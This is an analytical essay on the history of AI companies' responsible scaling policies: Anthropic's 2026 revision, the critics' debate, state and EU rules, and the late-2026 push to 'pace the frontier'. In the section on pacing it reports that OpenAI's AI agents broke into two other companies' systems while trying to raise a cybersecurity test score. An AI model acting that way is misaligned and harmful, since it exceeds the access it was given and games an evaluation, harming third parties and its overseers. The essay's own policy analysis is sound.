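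Karnofsky wrote that when he first promoted responsible scaling policies (RSPs), he already thought security against states was unachievable if transformative AI came very soon. He still thought it was worth agreeing that such security was desirable, starting work on it, and eventually working something out. So he knew from the beginning that one of the conditions might require a very long halt. He had wanted a halt like that for the whole world in 2023, but he opposed one by a single company.

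The second reason concerned honesty. If Anthropic declared a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, the policy would require the company to pause or slow down unilaterally, which could badly damage it with little visible benefit to the public. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant capabilities or that safeguards were on track. He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable calls. Two weeks before the revision, Anthropic had decided that its latest model did not cross a lower threshold for automated research, but admitted that its assessments were becoming more subjective than it would like.

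One commenter thought this pressure cast serious doubt on Anthropic's ability to govern itself, and objected that the company had responded by removing the consequences of an unwelcome finding. Karnofsky replied that he meant ordinary psychological pressure, like the reluctance to admit a mistake, and that executives had not imposed it. Such pressure is still a problem, because any company that judges for itself whether it must stop will have a reason to decide that it need not, and the reason gets stronger the more it would lose by stopping. Removing the requirement to stop makes it easier to be honest about the risk, but so would letting an outside body decide, as some critics had wanted in 2023.

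Karnofsky's third reason was the "grey zone", in which a company cannot make a good case that risks are low but also cannot convince most people that they are high. His example was the ASL-3 protections, which Anthropic activated in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that its models were unlikely to help people make certain weapons. More than nine months later, after a well-funded randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Anthropic said such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

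Karnofsky expected Anthropic to stay in the grey zone for a long time. If it paused there, he thought, others would see it as crying wolf, and its competitors would find it easier to recruit and raise money. He accepted that a unilateral pause might be right in some future situation, but had very little confidence that he could specify that situation in advance.

The grey zone is a serious problem for Karnofsky's 2023 case. He had hoped that people who disagreed about the risk could still agree on conditions that would justify a pause. But they would also have to agree on when those conditions were met, and the tests did not settle that. The commenter who had questioned Anthropic's ability to govern itself drew the opposite conclusion from the same evidence. If nobody can measure the risk, the commenter argued, no company can know that it is acting safely, so firm limits are needed more than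 before. Neither response solves the problem, because a precautionary limit would stop companies that may be doing nothing dangerous, and without one they can continue while nobody knows whether they are acting safely.

### What the old policy achieved

Karnofsky credited the old policy with making Anthropic's models harder to misuse for certain weapons. This took work from many teams with other priorities, and he thought they cooperated because the company had publicly declared the goal. He was unsure whether it had been worth the effort. Habryka doubted that the protections would hinder a serious attacker much, but said he might be wrong.

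Karnofsky considered the effect on security mixed. Anthropic had put more effort into security, but may have neglected routine work that protects against a wider range of threats. He was more positive about the report the company wrote to justify its ASL-3 protections. Staff who later wanted to change a safeguard knew they would have to explain the change in the next update.

Karnofsky concluded that these commitments work best when the target is "ambitious but achievable". Anthropic's record fits this. The company met its commitment when the safeguards were manageable, even though it had no proof that its models were dangerous, and it rewrote the policy before a much more demanding commitment could take effect. Critics in 2023 had predicted much the same pattern.

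### Did anyone promise a unilateral pause?

Karnofsky wrote that a substantial voluntary pause was never a core goal of RSPs. He had wanted to push companies to build safeguards quickly, to try out practices that regulators might later require, and to build agreement about the risks. Some readers thought he was rewriting history. One quoted his 2023 essay and pointed to his 2024 paper on if-then commitments. Karnofsky answered that the essay was consistent with his current view. He said it would have been strange to emphasise a consensus that would lead to regulation if he had been hoping for voluntary pauses.

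Karnofsky's 2024 paper does not list a unilateral pause among the benefits it describes. It also contains an escape clause that would let a company drop its commitments if a developer not bound by them came close to building more capable models.

| Text | When a company would pause | When it could continue anyway |
|---|---|---|
| METR, September 2023 | Its models' capabilities exceed what its protections can handle | Rivals' scaling poses unacceptable risks and the company has exhausted other remedies; it must say that its own scaling is no longer safe |
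| Anthropic, September 2023 | Its ability to scale outstrips its ability to follow its safety procedures | An extreme emergency, such as reckless scaling by a rogue state; the board can also amend the policy |
| Karnofsky, 2024 | A model has a dangerous capability and the matching protection is not ready | A developer outside the commitment is close to building more capable models |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | It has a clear lead, or all its close competitors have stronger safeguards | Most other situations |

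These texts support Karnofsky's account of his own position. He had said in 2023 that regulation would be necessary, and both METR's proposal and his 2024 paper allowed for competitors who didn't stop. But he acknowledged changing his mind about how useful it is to write down strict conditions in advance. He wrote that he would have pushed for a far less ambitious first version if he had known how hard people would find it to accept changes.

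The texts don't support the same defence of Anthropic. Karnofsky wrote that the company had always warned that it might revise its key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. But the exit in its first policy was for an extreme emergency, a much narrower case than ordinary competition. Anthropic had also told the British government that it was adopting its protocols unilaterally. In version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic wrote that it had previously committed to reducing its risks "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same".

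Habryka made a similar distinction. He said Karnofsky had been clear and consistent with him, and directed his complaint at other people at Anthropic. He wrote that employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company and that he should hold Anthropic to its thresholds. He cited Hubinger's comments from 2023 as an example. Hubinger replied that he had only been correcting a claim that the text was unclear about the conditions for a pause. Habryka compared this to a website that promises never to share its users' private messages, then changes the promise under a clause in its privacy policy and shares them.

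Hubinger is right about the literal question he was answering. But a reader in 2023 who asked when Anthropic would pause probably wanted to know what the company would do, and a promise it can withdraw as the conditions for pausing approach is little evidence of that. Karnofsky accepted that Anthropic was responsible for giving the impression of a binding commitment, but said he had seen few specific accounts of who had promised what, or of who had made important decisions because of it. Habryka's account of his conversations is one person's testimony, but Hubinger made his comments publicly.

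Under METR's escape clause, Anthropic would have had to admit that its own scaling was no longer safe in order to continue. It avoided this by rewriting the policy early. Karnofsky doubted that such an admission would have alarmed anyone. He thought other companies would only learn that they could abandon commitments as soon as these became inconvenient, and that an openly explained revision set a better example. He now thinks METR's wording was based on the assumption that people would learn much more about the risks from tests than they have. Version 3.0 of the policy contains a similar requirement. If Anthropic judges the industry's risks to be high and uses its rivals' conduct to justify continuing, it must describe its competitors and its efforts to get regulation.

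One commenter thought all of this missed the purpose of a commitment. A company binds itself in advance because it knows a race will make pausing look unattractive, and if its rivals believe the promise, they may behave differently. The commenter compared this with nuclear deterrence, where retaliation may be pointless after an attack but the threat of it can prevent one. Karnofsky's post did not discuss deterrence, but he had rejected a related comparison with the prisoner's dilemma, in which rivals would all do better if each held back. He believed some companies close behind the leaders would see a rival's pause as an opportunity. Nobody can test this now, because Anthropic's commitment was never credible enough to show how its competitors would have reacted.

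### Other companies

OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of Anthropic's first RSP, and Meta and xAI have published their own. Karnofsky wrote that he did not believe any leading AI company would stop or significantly slow down on its own because of such a policy. He thought it would distort planning at companies that care about the risks, and that other companies would abandon it once it became burdensome. This is a forecast, and he has an interest in it because he had just removed a pause commitment from his employer's policy, but he also helped design the model these companies followed.

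Karnofsky now expects more from comparing what companies do than from comparing their promises. He hopes that if Anthropic publishes good risk reports, other companies will feel pressure to match them. There is some sign of such scrutiny. One of his readers noted that Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, had publicly criticised how Anthropic ruled out dangerous capabilities in AI research. Such criticism may improve a company's tests, but it doesn't oblige any company to pause.

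### The threshold in November 2026

Anthropic soon had to apply its new policy to automated AI research, one of the capabilities that Karnofsky had feared would force a halt under the old one. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) used private data to examine the company's assessment of its models as of 15 July. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models was low but thought they might already have crossed the policy's threshold. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that METR calculated from Anthropic's private figures that progress had accelerated by a factor of 1.97, just short of the doubling that the threshold required. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed it by then.

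On 10 November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though Anthropic was uncertain about this.

Karnofsky had written that under the old policy, crossing the corresponding line would require Anthropic to pause or slow down. Under version 3.4, Anthropic must carry out security research, internal monitoring and alignment tests, and get outside reviews of its risk reports. It must delay its models only if one of the situations involving competitors applies. The old threshold was defined differently and applied to actual models, so Anthropic might have argued that it had not yet reached that threshold. Still, the situation critics asked about in 2023 had come very close to happening less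 than nine months after Anthropic removed the commitment.

The episode also gives Karnofsky some support. He thought Anthropic would have been under great pressure not to declare that it had met the threshold if doing so had meant a halt, and Anthropic did declare it. But it did so in a document for investors, to whom it had a legal duty to disclose risks, and Zinner found no separate announcement on its website. At the end of the month, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) described the company's recent measures as voluntary and still called a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable.

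## Which demand does more to bring binding rules?

Karnofsky and his critics agreed in 2023 that governments would have to act, but disagreed about which demand would get them to. In February 2026 Habryka reopened the argument in the comments under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky's post on Anthropic's revision. By his account, people working on AI safety could have told policymakers three years earlier that AI progress was already too fast, but most instead asked for commitments that would take effect only once tests showed danger. He thought this approach had failed, because the tests never produced clear conditions and nobody would accept the consequences. "If-then commitments are dead," he wrote, and he wanted people to return to asking for limits that apply immediately.

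He also thought the choice had used up a lot of resources, and guessed that about 60% of the field's talent and funding had gone into plans of this kind. Karnofsky replied that work on testing had started before RSPs and was useful without them, and that most people in AI safety worked on neither. Habryka later lowered some of his figures, and attributed perhaps 15–20% of the work at Anthropic to the RSP. All of these numbers are guesses by people with a stake in the argument, and none measures what the same staff would have achieved by lobbying.

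Karnofsky drew the opposite lesson from the same three years. Political will for slowing AI had fallen well short of his hopes, and some of the original hopes for RSPs now looked untenable. But he thought the lack of political will counted even more against campaigning for a pause now. He had seen roughly no appetite for limiting the size of training runs, and more appetite for rules based on tests.

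Habryka answered that he had never expected a sudden pause in 2023. He meant measures that slow development from the day they take effect, such as liability for harms, moratoriums on data centres or taxes on chips. So the two men were partly arguing about different policies, and weak support for a pause doesn't show that a tax on chips would have failed too.

Karnofsky and Habryka were closer on timing than either seemed to notice. Karnofsky now thought that a global pause in 2023 would have been worse than one at about the point where Anthropic's original RSP implied a halt, because the early pause would have held back a lot of alignment research and prevented almost no catastrophic risk. This departs from *We're Not Ready*, in which he had said he would pause in 2023. Habryka said he would probably have chosen to halt at the capabilities he expected by early 2027. Anthropic reported in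 November 2026 that it had met its threshold for automated AI research, so both men's preferred moment for a pause may be close.

### What became law

Company policies influenced legislation. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, notes that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act wrote the idea of a safety framework into state law. SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish such a framework, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state. It doesn't let the state stop a training run, and a developer can weaken its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons.

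The European Union went further on paper. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, includes a conditional pause. Under Measure 4.2, a company that signs agrees to continue developing, selling or using a model only if the company itself judges the systemic risks acceptable. Otherwise it must reduce the risks before proceeding, and withhold or withdraw the model if necessary. Signing is voluntary, though it helps a company show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. The Act lets the European Commission have a model restricted or withdrawn from the European market, but that power doesn't cover training.

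Habryka was therefore wrong that no company or country had signed on to if-then commitments. But he was right about what mattered most to him, since none of these rules sets a clear trigger for a government to halt development. Karnofsky agreed that no legislation had come close to requiring a pause under set conditions, or even to requiring specific, ambitious safeguards.

Karnofsky's explanation was that regulators find it much easier to require what developers already do, and that the policymakers he had observed cared enormously about not slowing the industry. He now put more hope in companies adopting safety measures that don't slow them down, which the law could then require of everyone. This approach may well produce better security and reporting, but it is unlikely to produce a pause, because it relies on measures that don't slow companies down.

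Hubinger went further in the same thread, calling it "extremely unlikely" that governments would turn RSPs into regulation. His 2023 defence of RSPs had depended on governments doing so. He now supported Anthropic's new policy for its transparency instead.

### Calls for direct limits

Habryka's best example of a rule that nearly became law was SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. He valued it because it would have made developers liable for harms, which required no agreement on tests. But the bill would also have made developers write and follow a safety protocol, so supporters of RSPs could cite it as an example too.

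His other example was the data-centre moratorium proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders and others in Congress. Voters have since sided against data centres in nearly every local ballot measure on the subject in November 2026, according to *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, 2026), which cites a count of 41 measures in ten states. But opponents mostly talk about electricity bills, water and air pollution. Habryka had conceded that some of the support rested on confused environmental claims, though he thought a general sense that AI was frightening mattered more. If he is wrong about that, the votes are weak evidence of support for slowing AI. Companies can also build their data centres elsewhere.

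In September 2026, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a much more direct measure, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits, and would pause advanced AI development. Companies that broke the law could face a "corporate death penalty" and individuals up to 20 years in prison, according to Long (龙) in *Anthropic CEO谈放缓AI研发*, a Chinese report on a television interview with Amodei. In that interview, Amodei rejected a complete ban because it would give up AI's medical benefits. The bill has not become law. By November, Casar was calling a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress, as Reason (2026) reported in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...*.

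The bill weakens Karnofsky's claim that there was no appetite for an immediate pause, at least as a description of late 2026, but it doesn't show that a majority exists. One campaigner in the February thread had worked for a conditional treaty and would gladly have accepted an unconditional one, but thought there was no appetite for either. The campaigner wanted the money spent on testing to go to lobbying and public awareness instead. Karnofsky also said he had long favoured raising awareness.

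The researcher Katja Grace thinks people in AI safety worry too much about getting regulation exactly right. In *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026), she argues that regulating AI too little is far more dangerous than regulating it too much, and that badly designed rules will usually just slow things down by accident. She also doubts that a stop would last forever, since people won't forget about a technology that useful. Her argument is a good answer to someone who fears losing the benefits of AI, but a weaker one to Karnofsky, who feared that a badly designed pause would leave development to the people who worry least.

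### The turn to pacing

By the time the bill appeared, the leading companies had begun calling for a slowdown themselves. That summer, AI agents at OpenAI broke into the systems of two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, calling the break-in the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally". Altman said it had forced OpenAI to pause its model training. OpenAI researchers were among the signatories of the "Pacing the Frontier" petition.

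Pacing means slowing capability gains without stopping development. Siegler (2026) pointed out in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* that in August there was still no formal agreement to do this, though the White House planned to vet the most advanced models before their general release. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, then wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until the companies had shared safety standards (quoted in Sloan, 2026, *Pacing consensus*).

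Amodei followed in September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps:

- Each leading company gives outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic promised to do this regardless of its competitors.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Some of this would need government support, because it raises legal difficulties.
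- Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, taking seriously the difficulty of verifying compliance.

Amodei still thought a pause in 2023 would have made little sense. The models of that time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so he saw nothing useful to do with the extra time. He compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. In his essay, Karnofsky had argued nearly the opposite, that researchers could already learn a great deal about alignment from existing models. By February 2026 he mostly agreed with Amodei, so the strongest remaining argument for a 2023 pause is Habryka's, that it would have made later pauses easier.

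Amodei's November essay set out principles for legislation. Besides risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, he wanted a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a much more capable new model to improve its successors. An agency could extend the period substantially. He also wanted the government to be able to block training or internal use of a model that posed an unacceptable risk, and proposed stopping models that reach certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety and security. That last proposal is an if-then commitment with the force of law, much as Karnofsky had hoped for in 2023, though the company Amodei heads had dropped its own version nine months earlier.

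Anthropic's voluntary steps were smaller. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on improving later ones. It had also delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. In the passage StanislavKrym (2026) reposted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Amodei called the delay very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and said no incident had prompted it.

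He continued to reject a general pause, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. But he added that if Anthropic ever came to believe AI could not be built safely, "we would stop". This promise of a unilateral pause has no stated test and no outside judge, so it is even harder to hold the company to than the policy it replaced.

On the day Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability (*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, The Next Web, 2026). As under an RSP, a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. OpenAI suggested measuring capability by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. Four days later, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in *Measuring model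 capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. OpenAI's plan therefore ran into the same measurement problem as RSPs.

### How much time pacing buys

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, tried to estimate the effect of these measures. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports median delays from the group's model, which are highly uncertain. The estimates for the waiting periods assume that companies apply them throughout the coming acceleration, but Anthropic has so far adopted the 14-day version only as an experiment.

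| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day waiting period | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90-day waiting period | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |

The six-week training delay does worst. In the model, it postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks that estimate is slightly too low. Research continues during the delay, and so does most of the progress.

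In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Olle Häggström (2026) does a rougher calculation. He supposes that it takes six more generations of Claude before Anthropic can no longer stop its AI, and that nothing advances during each 14-day wait. The six waits total 84 days. He considers even these assumptions generous, and thinks a company on track to destroy the world should delay doing so whatever its competitors do.

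Neither calculation is solid evidence about the future, but they are enough to test Amodei's plan against his own reasoning. He wrote in September that an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. By Lifland's figures, Amodei's proposed law would add a few months unless the agency lengthened the waiting period, and Anthropic's voluntary steps would add weeks.

Lifland doubts that even two years would be enough. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, much longer than the American lead over China, so it would probably require an international agreement. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States was serious, and then negotiate. If China seemed determined to keep racing, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing the race. In the meantime he would rather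 cap the computing power that companies may spend on AI research than rely on rules that require judging whether each model is safe, because those judgements will be contested whoever makes them. He would still rather the government made them than the companies.

Christiano, who defended RSPs in 2023 and recently joined OpenAI's board, has also moved towards stopping some work now. Speaking as a private citizen in an interview with Patel, *Paul Christiano* (2026), he argued that companies should pause algorithmic progress until they can secure their models and research secrets. This is still a conditional pause, but he thinks the condition for pausing has already been met.

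### Should one company stop first?

In the autumn of 2026 the argument turned to unilateral pauses, which Karnofsky had opposed in February. The blogger Scott Alexander criticised a strategy he called SURA, for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, describes it as the view that people who think their AI company is recklessly endangering the world should leave at once and tell the media and governments why. Alexander wanted to keep open the option for the more careful companies to build dangerous AI as far ahead of everyone else as they can, and use the lead to make it safe before releasing it.

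In a reply quoted by Pace (2026), in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, Alexander's first choice was a mutual pause that includes governments, and his second was a pause among the companies that care most about alignment. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, therefore thought the two sides differed less in practice than they appeared to. Buterin was harsher and thought that accelerating because "we are the good guys" amounts to the same plan whether a nationalist or a worried researcher proposes it.

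Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, objected that Alexander had attacked a weak version of the idea. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) proposes that one leading company publicly stop its frontier training runs, and perhaps its smaller capability experiments, on terms it sets. The company would move the staff to alignment and product work instead of dismissing them. If the pause didn't lead others to pause, the company would resume the work it had stopped.

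Alexander thought it would be easier to get companies to promise to pause if others did. Irving replied that such a promise requires a company to act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals are doing and why, which companies rarely do. Anthropic's experience of the "grey zone" supports Irving's point.

Irving's plan addresses part of Karnofsky's case against pausing alone, since a company that can resume risks losing only a limited part of its lead. But it doesn't remove his main worry, that competitors would treat the pause as an opportunity. A rival can wait if it knows the pause will end unless others join. Karnofsky had also argued that the leader in a race is the most credible party to offer a draw, which would be a reason to offer one while still ahead. He had a private document on the circumstances that would justify a unilateral pause, and said in February that he might publish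 a version of it.

Anthropic's training delay is a weak test of Irving's idea. It was unilateral and limited, but Anthropic continued its research and announced the delay only after it had begun. OpenAI's proposal came the same day, but Pachocki had been calling for slowdowns since September, so the delay probably did little to prompt it.

### What changed the politics

Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind in September. He said that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and that the Hugging Face breach had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents might do with greater capabilities. He didn't credit either campaign. Altman also mentioned the breach when he explained why AI development might need pacing.

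The timing supports them. Both campaigns had been running for almost three years by February 2026, when Karnofsky saw little political will and Habryka thought there was about as much of it as he had expected in 2023. The breach came within months, and by September the heads of rival companies were endorsing a slowdown. But executives have reason to prefer this explanation, because if a pause only recently began to make sense, Amodei was right to reject one earlier and his critics called for one too soon.

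The campaigns may still have shaped what the companies proposed. Amodei named METR, which developed the idea of RSPs, as an example of an embedded evaluator, and his proposal and OpenAI's both tie further progress to safeguards. People who demanded a stop can cite the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act and Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September with a warning about human extinction. Public attention to AI risk surged afterwards, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. Nobody can cleanly separate the effects of the two campaigns and the incidents, because they all acted on the same politicians.

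The events do fit Hubinger's 2023 forecast of repeated opportunities to legislate. Joe Carlsmith similarly expected, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, that political will might change dramatically once AI began to transform the world. If they are right, Karnofsky's judgement in February that the public would not support a slowdown was partly about the wrong moment, as was the case for demanding a slowdown in 2023.

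Karnofsky's fears about partial pauses remain untested because no legislature has passed a pause. The White House has so far led the federal response, with its vetting plan and an accord that encourages companies to accept embedded evaluators, but Karnofsky had trusted executive action less than legislation. The closest thing to evidence on the rest of his argument is Lifland's estimate that Anthropic's six weeks without a large training run delayed progress by only two or three days. If that estimate is correct, Karnofsky was right to worry about a ban that stops large training runs but lets all other work continue.
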